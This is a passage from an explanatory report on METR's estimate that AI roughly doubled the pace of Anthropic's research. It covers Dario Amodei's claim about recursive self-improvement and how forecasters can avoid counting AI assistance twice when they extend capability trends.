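The 1.9 implies a remarkable speedup in algorithms. If they supplied 42% of the earlier growth, and training computation has kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must now be about 3.1 times as fast:

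$$\frac{1.9 - 0.58}{0.42} \approx 3.1$$

The result ranges from 2.2 to 5.3 across METR's confidence interval. This range is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's judgement in August that its research was going less than twice as fast. Algorithms may supply more than 42% of the growth, or research may have sped up further since August. The index may also exaggerate the improvement, as METR acknowledges, because the tests favour tasks that are easy to check.

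METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. Dating models inconsistently can also make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year and always come out six months after training. A chart that used release dates for released models and end-of-training dates for unreleased ones would show 22.5 points of progress in the latest year, a false 1.5-fold acceleration. METR had enough internal data to avoid this mistake.

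Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic heavily redacted METR's roughly 100-page report. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

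METR has challenged Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of the company's February risk report and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and questions. In the November report, METR relied mainly on benchmark scores and other internal data.

Even if the 1.9 figure is right, one year of faster progress doesn't show how strong the feedback is. AI's share of the acceleration implies that algorithms are improving 2.7 times as fast. A feedback strength of about 0.6 would eventually produce that speedup, but stronger feedback that had not yet had its full effect could also produce it, as could a large one-time gain that is about to fade.

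### Amodei's claim

On 12 September, while METR was still at work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

Anthropic's public case for such a claim rested mostly on the work Claude was doing. In June the company had argued that the gains from this work would compound even if people kept choosing the direction. Days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published the index in which Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. Amodei presumably also knew scores that Naam could not have seen, for the models Anthropic had finished training over the summer.

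Naam and Amodei disagree less than it seems about what is already happening. Naam divides self-improvement into five types, from AI that makes researchers more productive to a runaway loop, and thinks the first two have made real progress. Amodei's statement is true if it refers to those two. METR's findings support a stronger claim, that AI has markedly sped up progress at Anthropic, but they cover only that company. They can't confirm that the same is true "across the industry", and OpenAI's flat results on research tasks give some reason for doubt. Neither the essay's claim nor METR's estimate shows that the acceleration would continue without more staff or chips.

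### Counting the same help twice

The trend in model capability from 2024 to 2026 already includes the effect of the help that researchers got from AI coding assistants in those years. A forecaster who multiplied that trend by a speedup from a 2025 trial would count the help twice.

A trend needs correcting for feedback only if the boost from AI will change. The table uses invented figures for a capability index that would rise by 12 points each year without AI. The boost is how much faster the index rises because of AI.

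| Year | Steady boost | Growth with steady boost | Growing boost | Growth with growing boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15.0 | 10% | 13.2 |
| 2 | 25% | 15.0 | 25% | 15.0 |
| 3 | 25% | 15.0 | 40% | 16.8 |
| 4 (to be forecast) | 25% | 15.0 | 55% | 18.6 |

If the boost is steady, the forecaster can extend the line and correctly predict 15 points for the fourth year. Adding 25% for AI would give 18.8, which is too high.

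With a growing boost, extending the three-year average of 15 gives a forecast that is 3.6 points too low. Starting from the latest year, 16.8, is better but still too low. Adding the whole 55% to that year gives 26, which is far too high, because 16.8 already includes a boost of 40%. The forecaster should add only the increase:

$$16.8 \times \frac{1.55}{1.40} = 18.6$$

Both series average 15 points over the first three years, so the average can't show which correction is right. The forecaster has to check whether growth rose within the period.

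A trend from before anyone used AI assistants would need the full boost, since 12 × 1.55 also gives 18.6. Few trends are entirely free of AI help, though. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites researchers who used AI to find better training methods in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022, but that early help was probably too small to matter here.

The boost can stay the same while the assistants keep improving, as the third row of the first table showed. Expecting better assistants next year therefore justifies a higher forecast only if they would add more to the growth rate than they do now. Outside inputs can also change the trend. If a chip shortage cut growth without AI from 12 points to 9, a steady 25% boost would give only 11.3 points, and extending the old trend would overestimate growth.

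Epoch AI's measured pace of progress has been nearly constant since 2024, at 14 to 16 points a year, so a forecaster who extends that trend should add nothing for the help coding assistants already give, only for growth in that help that the trend doesn't yet show. If METR is right, a forecaster who starts from Anthropic's pace before October 2025 should multiply it by about 1.9. The past year's pace already includes that acceleration, so multiplying it again would give 3.6 times the old pace.

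How much progress the next two years bring depends on whether the acceleration was a single step or the first of several. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, they will bring four years' worth of progress at that old rate. If the pace doubles again in each year, to four and then eight times the old rate, they will bring twelve. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident. thezvi warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that past measurements are noisy, and that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when a forecast reaches a given level of ability.
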